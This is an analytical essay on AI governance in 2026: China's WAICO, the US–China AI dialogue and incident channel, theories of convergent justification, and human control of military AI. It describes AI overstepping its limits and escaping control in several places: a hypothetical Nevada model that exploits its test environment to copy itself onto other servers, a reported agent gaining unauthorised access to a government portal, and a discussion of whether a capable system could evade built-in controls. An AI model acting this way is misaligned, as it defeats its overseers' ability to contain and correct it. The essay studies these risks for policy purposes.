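China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the 2025 conference. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Eight more, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The United States has not joined.

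Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. Three days later, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify, but still spoke of "getting the organization up and running" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026*, 2026). As of early December 2026, then, WAICO has a signed agreement and a headquarters city but is not yet a working institution.

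WAICO will operate outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). But UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called it a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

The founding agreement refers to AI that is, in the words of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), "beneficial, safe and fair". The Xinhua report *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (Sun and Zhou, 2026) lists the organisation's three priorities: helping developing countries build up their AI, matching countries' needs with suppliers, and supporting the UN's role. It adds that membership will not place "unnecessary" constraints on any country's AI development.

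Sovereign members would presumably each decide for themselves which constraints are "unnecessary", even though an order to stop a dangerous training run could be the most necessary constraint of all. WAICO therefore looks more like a club for sharing the benefits of AI than a survival pact. Its members have prudential reasons to join, such as training and cheap technology, and it barely claims a right to rule them.

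### A common planet and separate paths

In a 2013 speech in Moscow, Xi quoted a saying that only the wearer knows whether a shoe fits. On a generous reading, the doctrine of a shared future is only that all countries share one planet and its dangers, that all want to develop, and that each should otherwise choose its own institutions. Wang Yiwei, a professor of international relations at Renmin University in Beijing, defends the doctrine in roughly these terms, as a search for what civilisations have in common rather than the export of one civilisation's values.

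The doctrine would then be a thin universalism, close to the kind Walzer called reiterative. WAICO's principles include respect for the "diversity of civilizations", according to BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*. Xi told the 2026 conference that AI should be a "symphony of global collaboration" rather than one country's solo, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

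Some Chinese scholars give survival a more central place. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Yao Xu, Xin Yanyan and two colleagues at Fudan University argued in *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) that no country could stay immune from AI risks. They suggested that preventing these risks might be a shared issue that goes beyond the geopolitical interests of China and the US. That is almost the survival norm, although the claim that no country is immune gives each country only a self-interested reason to act.

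This reading explains why the doctrine appeals to governments of countries that colonial powers once ruled and lectured. They have good reason to like a universalism that leaves them alone. But Walzer's separate paths belong to peoples, and his main example is an oppressed people escaping its rulers, whereas in China's texts governments choose the path. The saying about shoes is persuasive because the wearer suffers if the shoe fits badly, but a government can choose a path that harms other people instead.

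### An order made of governments

Critics think this preference for governments is the point of the doctrine. Liza Tobin, a China specialist who has worked for the US government, studied the party's explanations of the phrase in 2018. She concluded that the party wants to replace America's alliances with partnerships centred on China, and wants the world to accept its authoritarian system as superior to electoral democracy. In 2020 Nadège Rolland of the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American think tank, described the goal as a loose and partial hegemony, mostly over developing countries.

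The AI texts offer some support for the view that sovereignty outranks individual rights. The Initiative uses *renlei quanyi*, the rights and interests of humanity, where a human rights lawyer would expect *renquan*, the ordinary word for human rights. Humanity as a whole cannot go to court, though a Uyghur woman whom police in Xinjiang detain after a surveillance system flags her might want to. When foreign governments complain on behalf of people like her, Beijing calls it interference.

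The Initiative's clause about obeying local laws has a similar effect. Since 2023 China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". An American company that offered a chatbot there could not let it discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square freely. Under the Initiative, complying with this restriction would count as respecting China's sovereignty.

Chinese diplomats also use "shared future" to describe relations between two states. The spokesperson who answered Carney called China and Thailand "a community with a shared future", and two days earlier he had spoken of building one with Cuba. In these cases the phrase means little more than friendship between governments.

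Critics can take this too far. Tobin and Rolland infer Beijing's aims largely from what the party writes, and a government that wants influence may still be right about a principle. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) says China wants to set the rules for using AI, but Bessent has much the same ambition for American values. Sovereign equality also protects people in small countries with no AI industry, which have few other defences against a foreign company or government that wants to run their public services.

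The stronger criticism is that the thin reading gives no way to decide between a government and its people when they want different things. The Chinese texts consistently put the government's wishes first.

### Tianxia, a world without an outside

Zhao Tingyang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences is the best-known Chinese philosopher of world order. His theory, which does not begin with governments, revives the ancient idea of *tianxia*, "all under heaven". About three thousand years ago the Zhou, a small people, overthrew a larger power and had to govern many others stronger than themselves. In Zhao's account, they could not rely on force, so they designed a system in which everyone gained more from belonging than from rebelling.

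Zhao draws two main principles from this history. The first is that the world should have no outside, so that nobody counts as a foreigner or an incurable enemy. The second is a test of progress he calls Confucian improvement. It is stricter than the economists' Pareto improvement, which requires only that at least one person gain and nobody lose. If AI doubled American incomes and left Chinese incomes unchanged, it would pass the Pareto test but fail Zhao's, because he requires each party to gain only if the others gain too.

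Zhao applied his philosophy to AI in a 2018 essay, arguing that a machine able to reflect on itself and rewrite its own rules could end human history, and that people would be foolish to build one. As a last resort, he imagined a "Gödel bomb", named after the logician Kurt Gödel. Engineers would write the controls so that any command to delete them also destroyed the system. It is doubtful that this could work, since a dangerously intelligent system might find a way around the controls without deleting them. But Zhao is plainly concerned about humanity as a whole, whichever state people live in.

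Tianxia conflicts with Chinese policy on a basic point, though the two are easy to confuse, partly because officials like to quote old sayings about all under heaven. China's policy is based on sovereign states that stay out of each other's affairs. Zhao thinks a body like the UN, where states bargain for their own interests, cannot represent the world, and he wants an institution that would. If the world has no outside, no country's affairs are wholly internal, and the principle of non-interference loses most of its meaning.

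Zhao's critics include Chinese scholars. The Fudan historian Ge Zhaoguang objects that the historical tianxia had a civilised centre and a barbarian edge, and that emperors often expanded it by force. William Callahan, a political scientist, argued in 2008 that Zhao's system would replace Western hegemony with a new hierarchy. Xu Jilin, a historian in Shanghai, wants to keep the idea of tianxia but remove its centre and ranks.

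Someone would have to run Zhao's world institution, and he says little about how ordinary people could remove them. That objection stands even if, as he can reply, he is describing an ideal and not defending the emperors. A theory that makes humanity the subject of politics can neglect individuals as easily as one that starts from states.

### Whether survival is owed to people or to states

Suppose a government is building a dangerous AI system in a sealed facility, and an accident there could kill millions of its own citizens but nobody abroad. If human survival has value in itself, the risk of those deaths gives outsiders a reason to object. Under China's doctrine, outsiders may offer advice and help, but pressure counts as interference.

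China does accept some limits on what a government may do to its own people. At the UN's 2005 World Summit, it joined other governments in recognising a responsibility to protect populations from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. But these four crimes do not include reckless engineering, and the Security Council, where China has a veto, must authorise any use of force on these grounds.

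If the AI system could escape and spread abroad, however, neighbouring governments could complain that the project threatens their own countries, and China's doctrine would support them. They would base this complaint on sovereignty, without needing to appeal to humanity, much as a country may object when a neighbour's factory poisons a river they share.

The doctrine values everyone's survival. The Initiative uses the same word, *mingyun*, for the fate of all humanity and for the community it wants to build, and nothing in it suggests that Chinese lives matter more than others. But the duties it sets out fall on governments and developers, and only governments seem entitled to demand that others fulfil them. A pact with Washington could work on that basis, since governments make and keep pacts anyway, though it would offer little to people whose own government put regime survival ahead of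 their lives.

Western governments have a rival text that is meant to be just as universal, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty* reported that the European Union, Britain and the United States were among the first to sign it, in September 2024. The convention's preamble calls for a "globally applicable" legal framework that preserves "shared values". Unlike China's texts, the convention requires governments to provide remedies for people whose human rights an AI system has violated, so individuals can make claims against their own state.

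The convention is no thinner than the Chinese doctrine, since it includes a promise to protect democratic institutions, which a one-party state could hardly make in good faith. But it leaves out national defence and does not require governments to apply it to activities that protect their national security. It might therefore do no more than the Initiative to help someone endangered by a military AI system.

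Georgia has signed the WAICO agreement and, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the convention. It may see no conflict between protecting individual rights and respecting every state's chosen path, or it may expect neither signature to burden it much.

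## The US–China AI dialogue of 2026: one agreement, different reasons

The United States and China made an agreement about AI in September 2026 without settling whose values it should serve. Each government published its own version in nearly the same words, but officials in Washington and Beijing have given different reasons for it. Some philosophers think such an agreement can be fully legitimate as long as each party has a sufficient reason of its own, while others think the parties need to share reasons.

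### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two countries had held talks on AI before. Their presidents agreed to them at a summit in San Francisco in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva the following May, according to Fudan University. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The talks did not continue under the next American president, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*.

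Trump's officials showed little interest in reviving AI talks with China until spring 2026, when Anthropic's new model Mythos alarmed both governments, as *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reported. The two presidents met in Beijing in May. A few days later, a Chinese spokesperson announced that they had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

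That same spring, an AI error nearly caused a clash between the two countries. An American military analyst used a chatbot to process intelligence about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and it reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN broke the story on 18 September, and Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, suggests that it led to the incident channel because negotiators met two days later. The timing is weak evidence, since Reuters had already reported plans for AI talks in July, as Asia Times (2026) noted. Neither government has publicly connected the ship with the channel.

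The negotiators met in New York to discuss trade. China's commerce ministry counted their session on AI as the first dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, after the summit in Washington, both governments announced the dialogue and the channel.

### The two texts, line by line

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) is the American account of the summit. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its main lines, which closely match the official Chinese list.

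| Subject | White House fact sheet | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
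| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Iran | Can never have a nuclear weapon | Should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons |
| Rare earths | The two countries are working to restore shipments to "appropriate levels" | No mention |

The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. His administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, but researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. By the researchers' definition, the chatbot that misread the cargo ship's business would not have caused an "SI incident".

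The line on Iran is a small example of agreement for different reasons. Both governments oppose an Iranian bomb, but Washington states a flat prohibition, while Beijing appeals to a promise Iran made.

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz found it unclear which events would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that two days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, there was still no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Huxiu adds that the governments disagreed about who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security, and that China did not want the United States to set the threshold alone.

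Bessent offered some detail on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. In the same speech, he warned that interests do not always coincide and added that the two countries' approaches "will not always converge". Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to protect the American lead, which also made detailed rules less likely.

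The meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November left most of the gaps open. Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026), and Trump spoke against global regulation. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on basic safety measures. But the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Bessent described an understanding on human involvement in military decisions that is more definite than anything in the September texts.

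### Agreeing without asking why

In 1947 UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, asked thinkers from many traditions for their views on human rights. In his introduction to their answers, the French philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled someone's astonishment that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. The champions replied that "we agree about the rights but on condition that no one asks us why".

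The reasons still mattered to Maritain, a Catholic who believed in natural law and thought his own were the true ones. But he saw that people could reach the same practical conclusions from incompatible starting points. In *Man and the State* (1951) he warned that people start arguing again when they have to rank the rights or decide how one limits another.

Philosophers have since turned this into a theory of public justification, which concerns when a rule is justified to everyone who must live under it. In *Free Public Reason* (1996), Fred D'Agostino distinguished consensus justification, which appeals to reasons that all parties share, from convergence justification, which appeals to different reasons for different parties, each sufficient for the party that holds it.

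Suppose a village bans building work on Sunday mornings. The vicar wants quiet for the service, a nurse wants to sleep after her night shift, and the hotel owner wants his guests to come back. If each would support the ban for their own reason alone, convergence justifies it, even though the hotel owner doesn't share the vicar's religious reason.

Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier are the best-known defenders of convergence. In a 2009 article, they argued that demanding shared reasons is unfair to religious citizens, who would have to set aside their real reasons. They require only that a reason be intelligible, meaning that others can see why it counts as a reason for the person who gives it, judged by that person's own standards. The vicar's reason is intelligible to an atheist who thinks the vicar is wrong about God.

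In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly argued that judges who disagree about the foundations of law can often agree on who should win a case, and on a modest explanation that doesn't address those foundations. He thought this showed respect, since a judge who loses the argument over one case doesn't have to give up her deepest convictions.

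Sunstein also described the reverse, in which people accept an abstraction but disagree about what it covers. Constitutions contain many agreements of this kind, such as freedom of speech, which everyone can vote for while disagreeing about libel. The September agreement is much closer to this type, because both governments accepted a channel for "incidents" without deciding what an incident is. Sunstein most valued agreements that settle particular cases and leave the theory open, but Washington and Beijing have so far settled neither the theory nor the cases.

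### What each government said it wanted

American officials gave these reasons:

- Preventing mistakes: Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".
- Shared risks: He wanted the two countries to guard against dangers they have in common and to keep human judgment in command of the technology.
- Staying ahead: After Shenzhen, he said that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, as AsiaOne reported.

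Chinese officials and state media gave these:

- Human control: Xi wants AI to remain under human control and wants the two countries to prevent its misuse.
- Stable relations: China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) hoped that cooperation on technology would become a new support for strategic stability between the two countries. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* saw the same motive in the Geneva talks, which China treated somewhat like its earlier climate dialogues with the United States.
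- Development: The Chinese spokesperson who announced the dialogue in May said that the two leading AI powers should work together so that AI contributes to human progress and the common welfare.

Preventing mistakes would by itself give either government enough reason to want an incident channel. If American troops had boarded the cargo ship, both countries would have faced a crisis that neither wanted. The two governments therefore share this reason, but it may be purely self-interested on both sides, so their consensus does not guarantee a moral basis.

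Keeping AI under human control could also be reason enough for the channel, for anyone who takes the danger of losing it seriously. Xi's government says it does, and Bessent speaks as if he does. But Trump called fears of an AI catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" to help China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), so it is hard to know whose reason counts as America's. Gaus and Vallier wrote about individuals, whereas a government contains many people, who may support the same policy for reasons their colleagues reject.

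The goal of stable relations would justify a dialogue on almost any subject. It is also a poor basis for an emergency channel, because it weakens when relations are bad. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled several military meetings and suspended climate talks. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump to do the right thing on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to relations. If Beijing sees the AI channel mainly as a sign of friendship, it might close the channel during a crisis, when the two sides most need it.

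The wish to stay ahead does not support the channel and is a reason to report little through it. This matters for convergence in particular, because a party that may rely on its own reasons to support a rule may also rely on them to reject one. A consensus theorist could tell Washington that American leadership is no ground for refusing a safety rule, since China cannot share that aim. Gaus and Vallier would have to accept it as a ground if it was intelligible and strong enough.

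### Whether each side can respect the other's reasons

An American official can easily recognise human control as a moral reason, since keeping machines from killing people by accident is about as close to thin morality as a policy can get. A Chinese official could say the same of preventing a mistaken attack on a ship's crew.

The American wish to lead is a harder case. Many Americans hold it on moral grounds, because they think a free society is less likely to use powerful AI for oppression. A Chinese official could understand this view and still find it insulting. Similarly, an American may see Beijing's demand for respect between governments as a moral claim about equality or as a way to protect the party from criticism. The May list in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". By September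 both governments had put "respect" first, though they probably do not mean quite the same thing by it.

Suspicion is a bigger obstacle than disagreement. Shortly before the September summit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the two countries to cooperate on regulating the most advanced AI. Trump suspected that such fears served China, while Chinese leaders and official media dismissed Amodei's warnings as fearmongering meant to keep America ahead, ChinaTechNews.com reported. Both sides took much the same safety argument for a trick by the other. Some Chinese commentators also thought Washington wanted talks only because it was losing ground, Asia Times reported.

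Much of this would make convergence impossible. The philosopher Jonathan Quong, who favours shared reasons, has argued that people must be sincere in the justifications they offer one another. Vallier can accept a version of this, since a pretended reason is not sufficient for anybody. But if each government believes that the other's stated reason is a pretence, neither has grounds to think that the agreement is justified to both of them. Rhetoric had cooled by the time of the summit, but that is weak evidence that either government had changed its mind.

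### What comparisons of policy documents can show

Overlap between the two countries' wider policies would be some evidence that the September wording was more than a diplomatic convenience. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Saad Siddiqui, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues compared more than 40 government and company documents from the two countries, reading them in the original languages. They used an adapted version of AGORA, an archive of AI rules, to classify the risks and the proposed remedies in each document separately. They found strong or moderate overlap on several topics, including concern about transparency and system reliability.

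*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an older and broader survey by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard, covered 36 sets of AI principles from around the world, including American and Chinese ones. Every set included something on fairness, but only 69 per cent included human control of technology, the norm that Xi and Bessent now both invoke. It was one of the two least common of the survey's eight themes.

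These studies are good evidence that officials and companies in both countries share many concerns, which would give negotiators a place to start. They are much weaker evidence that the two sides have the same reasons for those concerns. A Chinese regulator may want transparent algorithms so that the state can supervise companies, while an American regulator may want them so that a rejected loan applicant can challenge a bank. A researcher who sorts documents by topic would put both under transparency.

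The same problem arises with the summit texts. In May the White House adopted Xi's phrase about strategic stability, according to The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026). Liu concluded that the two governments meant different things by it, so a count of shared phrases would overstate their agreement. She called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". Ambiguity helps end a summit on good terms, but an official who has to decide quickly whether to send an alert needs clearer language.

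### An escape in Nevada

Suppose a company in Nevada is testing a new AI model. The model finds a flaw in its test environment and copies itself to other servers the company rents in the same state. Engineers notice six hours later and delete every copy they can find. The company tells the US government, which decides not to use the channel. A month later a newspaper reports the escape, and Beijing demands to know why nobody warned it.

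American officials answer that the channel exists to stop the two governments from misreading each other. No Chinese computer was involved, and nothing that happened could have looked like an attack. An alert would also have revealed a weakness in one of America's best models to a competitor.

Chinese officials reply that the channel exists to keep AI under human control, and no human controlled this system for six hours. The engineers could not be sure they had found every copy. If one had reached a server in Guangdong, China would have needed the warning at once.

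Each government can cite the agreement for its position, because whether an escape counts as an "incident" depends on what the channel is for. Each can also quote statements its own leaders made before the escape, so neither is obviously making up an excuse. If the company had been in Hangzhou, the two governments might well have swapped arguments. Events of this general kind already happen. ChinaTechNews.com reported that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June 2026.

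### Whether convergence is enough

Lawyers usually settle disputes over a treaty's meaning by applying article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, reading the treaty's words in their context and in the light of its "object and purpose". The September texts are not a treaty, but any sensible reader would interpret them in a similar way. This method can fail with a convergent agreement because each party had its own purpose. The only stated purpose, exchanging views on risks and benefits, applies to the dialogue, so it can't be used to interpret the terms on the channel.

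The United States and the Soviet Union did better in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The negotiators wrote the shared purpose of preventing nuclear war into the condition for notification. A Soviet officer deciding whether to report an incident could ask if it might start a war, and he knew that the Americans would judge his decision by the same test.

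A defender of convergence could accept all this and still think the 2026 agreement is legitimate. Neither government had to pretend to share the other's philosophy, and China did not have to justify itself in the language of liberal democracy. The channel also has no authority to give orders, and if an institution needs legitimacy in proportion to its power, a telephone line needs much less than a court. The two countries might not have set up the line at all if they had needed to share more of their reasons.

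Gaus also had an account of how parties with different reasons can end up with one binding rule. In *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), he asked which possible rules every party would prefer to having no rule, and called these eligible. Suppose negotiators consider three reporting rules:

- A narrow rule covers accidents that have already harmed the other country.
- A middle rule also covers accidents that could still harm it.
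- A broad rule covers every loss of control, including those that engineers have fully contained.

Suppose Washington likes the narrow rule best and the middle one second, but prefers no rule to the broad one. Beijing likes the broad rule best, then the middle one, then the narrow one, and prefers any of them to no rule. The narrow and middle rules would then be eligible, but the broad one would not, because Washington has sufficient reason to reject it.

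Convergence does not determine which of the two remaining rules to adopt. Gaus thought practice would usually settle such a choice, because once most people follow one eligible rule, everyone has reason to follow it, including those who would have preferred another. If the governments settled on the middle rule, Washington would have a reason to report an accident that the narrow rule would have let it hide. This resembles a content-independent reason, and it would give the channel more authority than either government's day-to-day interests could.

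Two governments, however, have no larger group whose habits could settle the matter, and a few disputed cases might prevent the practice from forming. Gaus also doubted that agents who care only about their own goals can sustain moral rules, so he would not have counted a pact of pure self-interest as a success for his theory. If the United States gained such a lead that it preferred having no channel to accepting even the narrow rule, no rule would remain eligible, and the channel would turn out to have been a modus vivendi.

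ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thinks the working-level contacts are meant to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Officials could build up practice deliberately by using the dialogue to go through hypothetical accidents and record which ones both sides would report. They would probably agree about the cargo ship and disagree about Nevada. Each recorded answer would give later officials a precedent to cite, even if their superiors never agreed on why the channel exists.

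The two governments could start from their shared wish to avoid mistakes, which would justify a narrow channel even if their views did not converge. To cover accidents like the one in Nevada, they would need either a shared view of the danger or a bargain in which each side reports some things that only the other thinks important. A bargain is easier to reach, but they would have to negotiate again when a case came up that they had not foreseen, and they might not have time to do that if a system had escaped.

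Other countries would have no part in those negotiations. Gaus and Vallier hold that a rule must be justified to everyone subject to it, and on a narrow view only two governments are subject to this one. But Australia would have an obvious interest in hearing about an escaped American system, and the September texts don't require anyone to inform Australia.

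## Human control of military AI: whose survival is protected

The United States and China have yet to agree on what counts as an AI incident, but they have come closer to a common rule for weapons. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, according to Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved when armed forces use AI to make decisions. Both commitments protect ordinary people from a machine's mistake and preserve a ruler's power to decide, and a government might care much more about one of these effects than the other.

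### What the governments have put in writing

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They signed no joint document, but each government published its own account. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records their agreement that there must be "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The same sentence appears in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (The White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The agreement followed months in which China had reportedly resisted any talks on nuclear arms (GZERO Media, *China says no to AI-powered nukes*).

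Both accounts add that the two countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, but Beijing gave this sentence less prominence. China's main summary of the meeting, which Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* sets beside the American one, includes the nuclear commitment but omits the one on military AI. On the Chinese side, that commitment appears only in a ministry spokesperson's longer overview.

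The nuclear commitment covers only the decision to use a weapon. An AI system could still sift the radar and satellite data that persuade a president he is under attack. A month before Lima, Biden's government had issued stricter rules for its own forces. Unlike the Lima texts, those rules also covered how the president is informed, keeping a human in the loop for every step critical to "informing and executing" his decision.

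The evidence for the 2026 understanding is much thinner. Bessent described it on CNBC the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and his wording shifted as he spoke. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, and later that no major operation should begin without a human involved, AsiaOne reported. The first version would cover a drone choosing which truck to hit, but the later ones might not.

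Beijing has not publicly confirmed any of these versions. The official Chinese account of the meeting, from Xinhua, includes Xi's statement that AI must always remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions or an agreement on them. The subject may well have come up, since American media had reported that autonomous weapons were on the agenda for the May summit in Beijing, though The Wire China noted that neither government had confirmed this. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, when they could put the arrangement in writing.

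"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control". Humans were involved at every stage of the cargo ship scare in the spring, but a senior analyst prevented a clash because they had the time and authority to doubt the machine. American policy before Shenzhen also did not require a person to approve each attack. A 2023 Pentagon directive asked only that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which permits some weapons to select and strike targets by themselves.

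### Why a ruler would want this rule

An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent. In China the order would come from the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. If either leader let a machine decide whether to launch, he would lose the last chance to refuse, and a false alarm could destroy both his country and his government. Even a dictator who cared nothing for his people would have a self-interested reason to keep that decision for himself.

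A ruler's people have at least as strong a reason as he does to want him to keep control of nuclear weapons, so the nuclear pledge serves both. This makes the pledge easy to accept and almost useless as evidence of motive, because a humane government and a selfish one would both sign it.

A ruler's interest in control can weaken when he expects to die soon. In the early 1980s Soviet leaders worried that American missiles could kill them within minutes, before they could order a reply. Their engineers considered a system that would retaliate automatically, but Perimeter, the system they put into service in 1985, still needed people to launch the missiles. Officers in a deep bunker could have done so if the leadership had activated Perimeter in a crisis and sensors had then detected nuclear explosions while contact with the general staff was lost.

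Perimeter benefited everybody in one way, because a leader who knew that retaliation was assured could wait to see whether a warning was false. But it also shows that governments will agree in advance to hand over even the decision to launch nuclear weapons if they fear that an enemy could otherwise destroy them without facing retaliation. The Soviet leaders stopped short of handing that decision to a machine, but machines were much less capable then.

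### What the official texts protect

China's 2015 National Security Law defines national security by listing what must be free from threat. The list starts with the regime ("state power" in some translations), followed by sovereignty, unity and territory, and then the people's welfare. Under the next article, the purpose of national security work is the people's security, but its foundation is political security, which includes the Communist Party's rule.

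Xi raised the same concern in Lima. According to the Chinese text that Pekingnology reproduces, he listed China's "path and system" among four red lines that the United States must not challenge, and called the red lines the most important "guardrails and safety nets" for the relationship. American officials use "guardrails" to mean limits on dangerous AI. In the Chinese text, Biden also says that the United States does not seek to change China's system. The American account of the meeting omits this assurance but mentions human rights, another red line on Xi's list.

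China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, made a similar connection after the Washington summit in September 2026. Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports that he said respect between the two countries includes respecting each one's choice of social system and its core interests. He then said the presidents had agreed to prevent the misuse of AI. A month later, he told American visitors that AI should stay under human control and "safeguard common security", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Given how Chinese law defines security, he could want AI to safeguard the party's rule too.

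American texts deserve the same scrutiny. An executive order Trump signed in January 2025 made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. His introduction to the AI Action Plan that July called "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance a national security imperative. The White House website lists "Lead the World in AI" as the first of its top priorities.

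Dominance is a rank among countries, so the United States could lose it with every American still alive and the Constitution still in force. The Communist Party could likewise lose power with every Chinese citizen still alive. Official texts in both countries give the people's good as the purpose, but they treat American dominance or Party rule as indispensable to it. They say little about what should happen if dominance or Party rule conflicts with the people's good.

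The comparison has limits, because the American system survives a president's election defeat, while China's would end with Communist Party rule. But leaders everywhere also have personal interests to protect. On the day Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, they and Putin issued a "Declaration toward Peace". It repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's sentence about nuclear war, did not mention the wars in Ukraine or Iran, and set no timetable for talks on nuclear risk. Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

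In the same declaration, the three countries told international courts not to interfere in their affairs. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, read most of the declaration as a way to shield its signatories from accountability. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reported that Trump had said beforehand that the three would discuss protecting their sovereignty from "rogue globalist organizations such as the International Criminal Court". None of the three countries belongs to that court, so they have a principled objection to its claiming power over their citizens. But the court has had a warrant out for Putin's arrest since 2023, so in signing a text that defended humanity's survival, he was also defending his own freedom.

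### When a regime and its people need different things

Most obviously, a government might gamble with its people's lives because it fears losing a race. A weapon that waits for human approval reacts more slowly than one that doesn't. If Beijing thought American drones would soon fight without human approval, it might stop requiring approval for its own. Losing a war over Taiwan could bring down the Communist Party, whereas uncontrolled escalation is only a possibility. American officials face a similar temptation. Bessent said that human involvement had "nothing to do with competition", but three days before the Shenzhen meeting his government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips to stay ahead.

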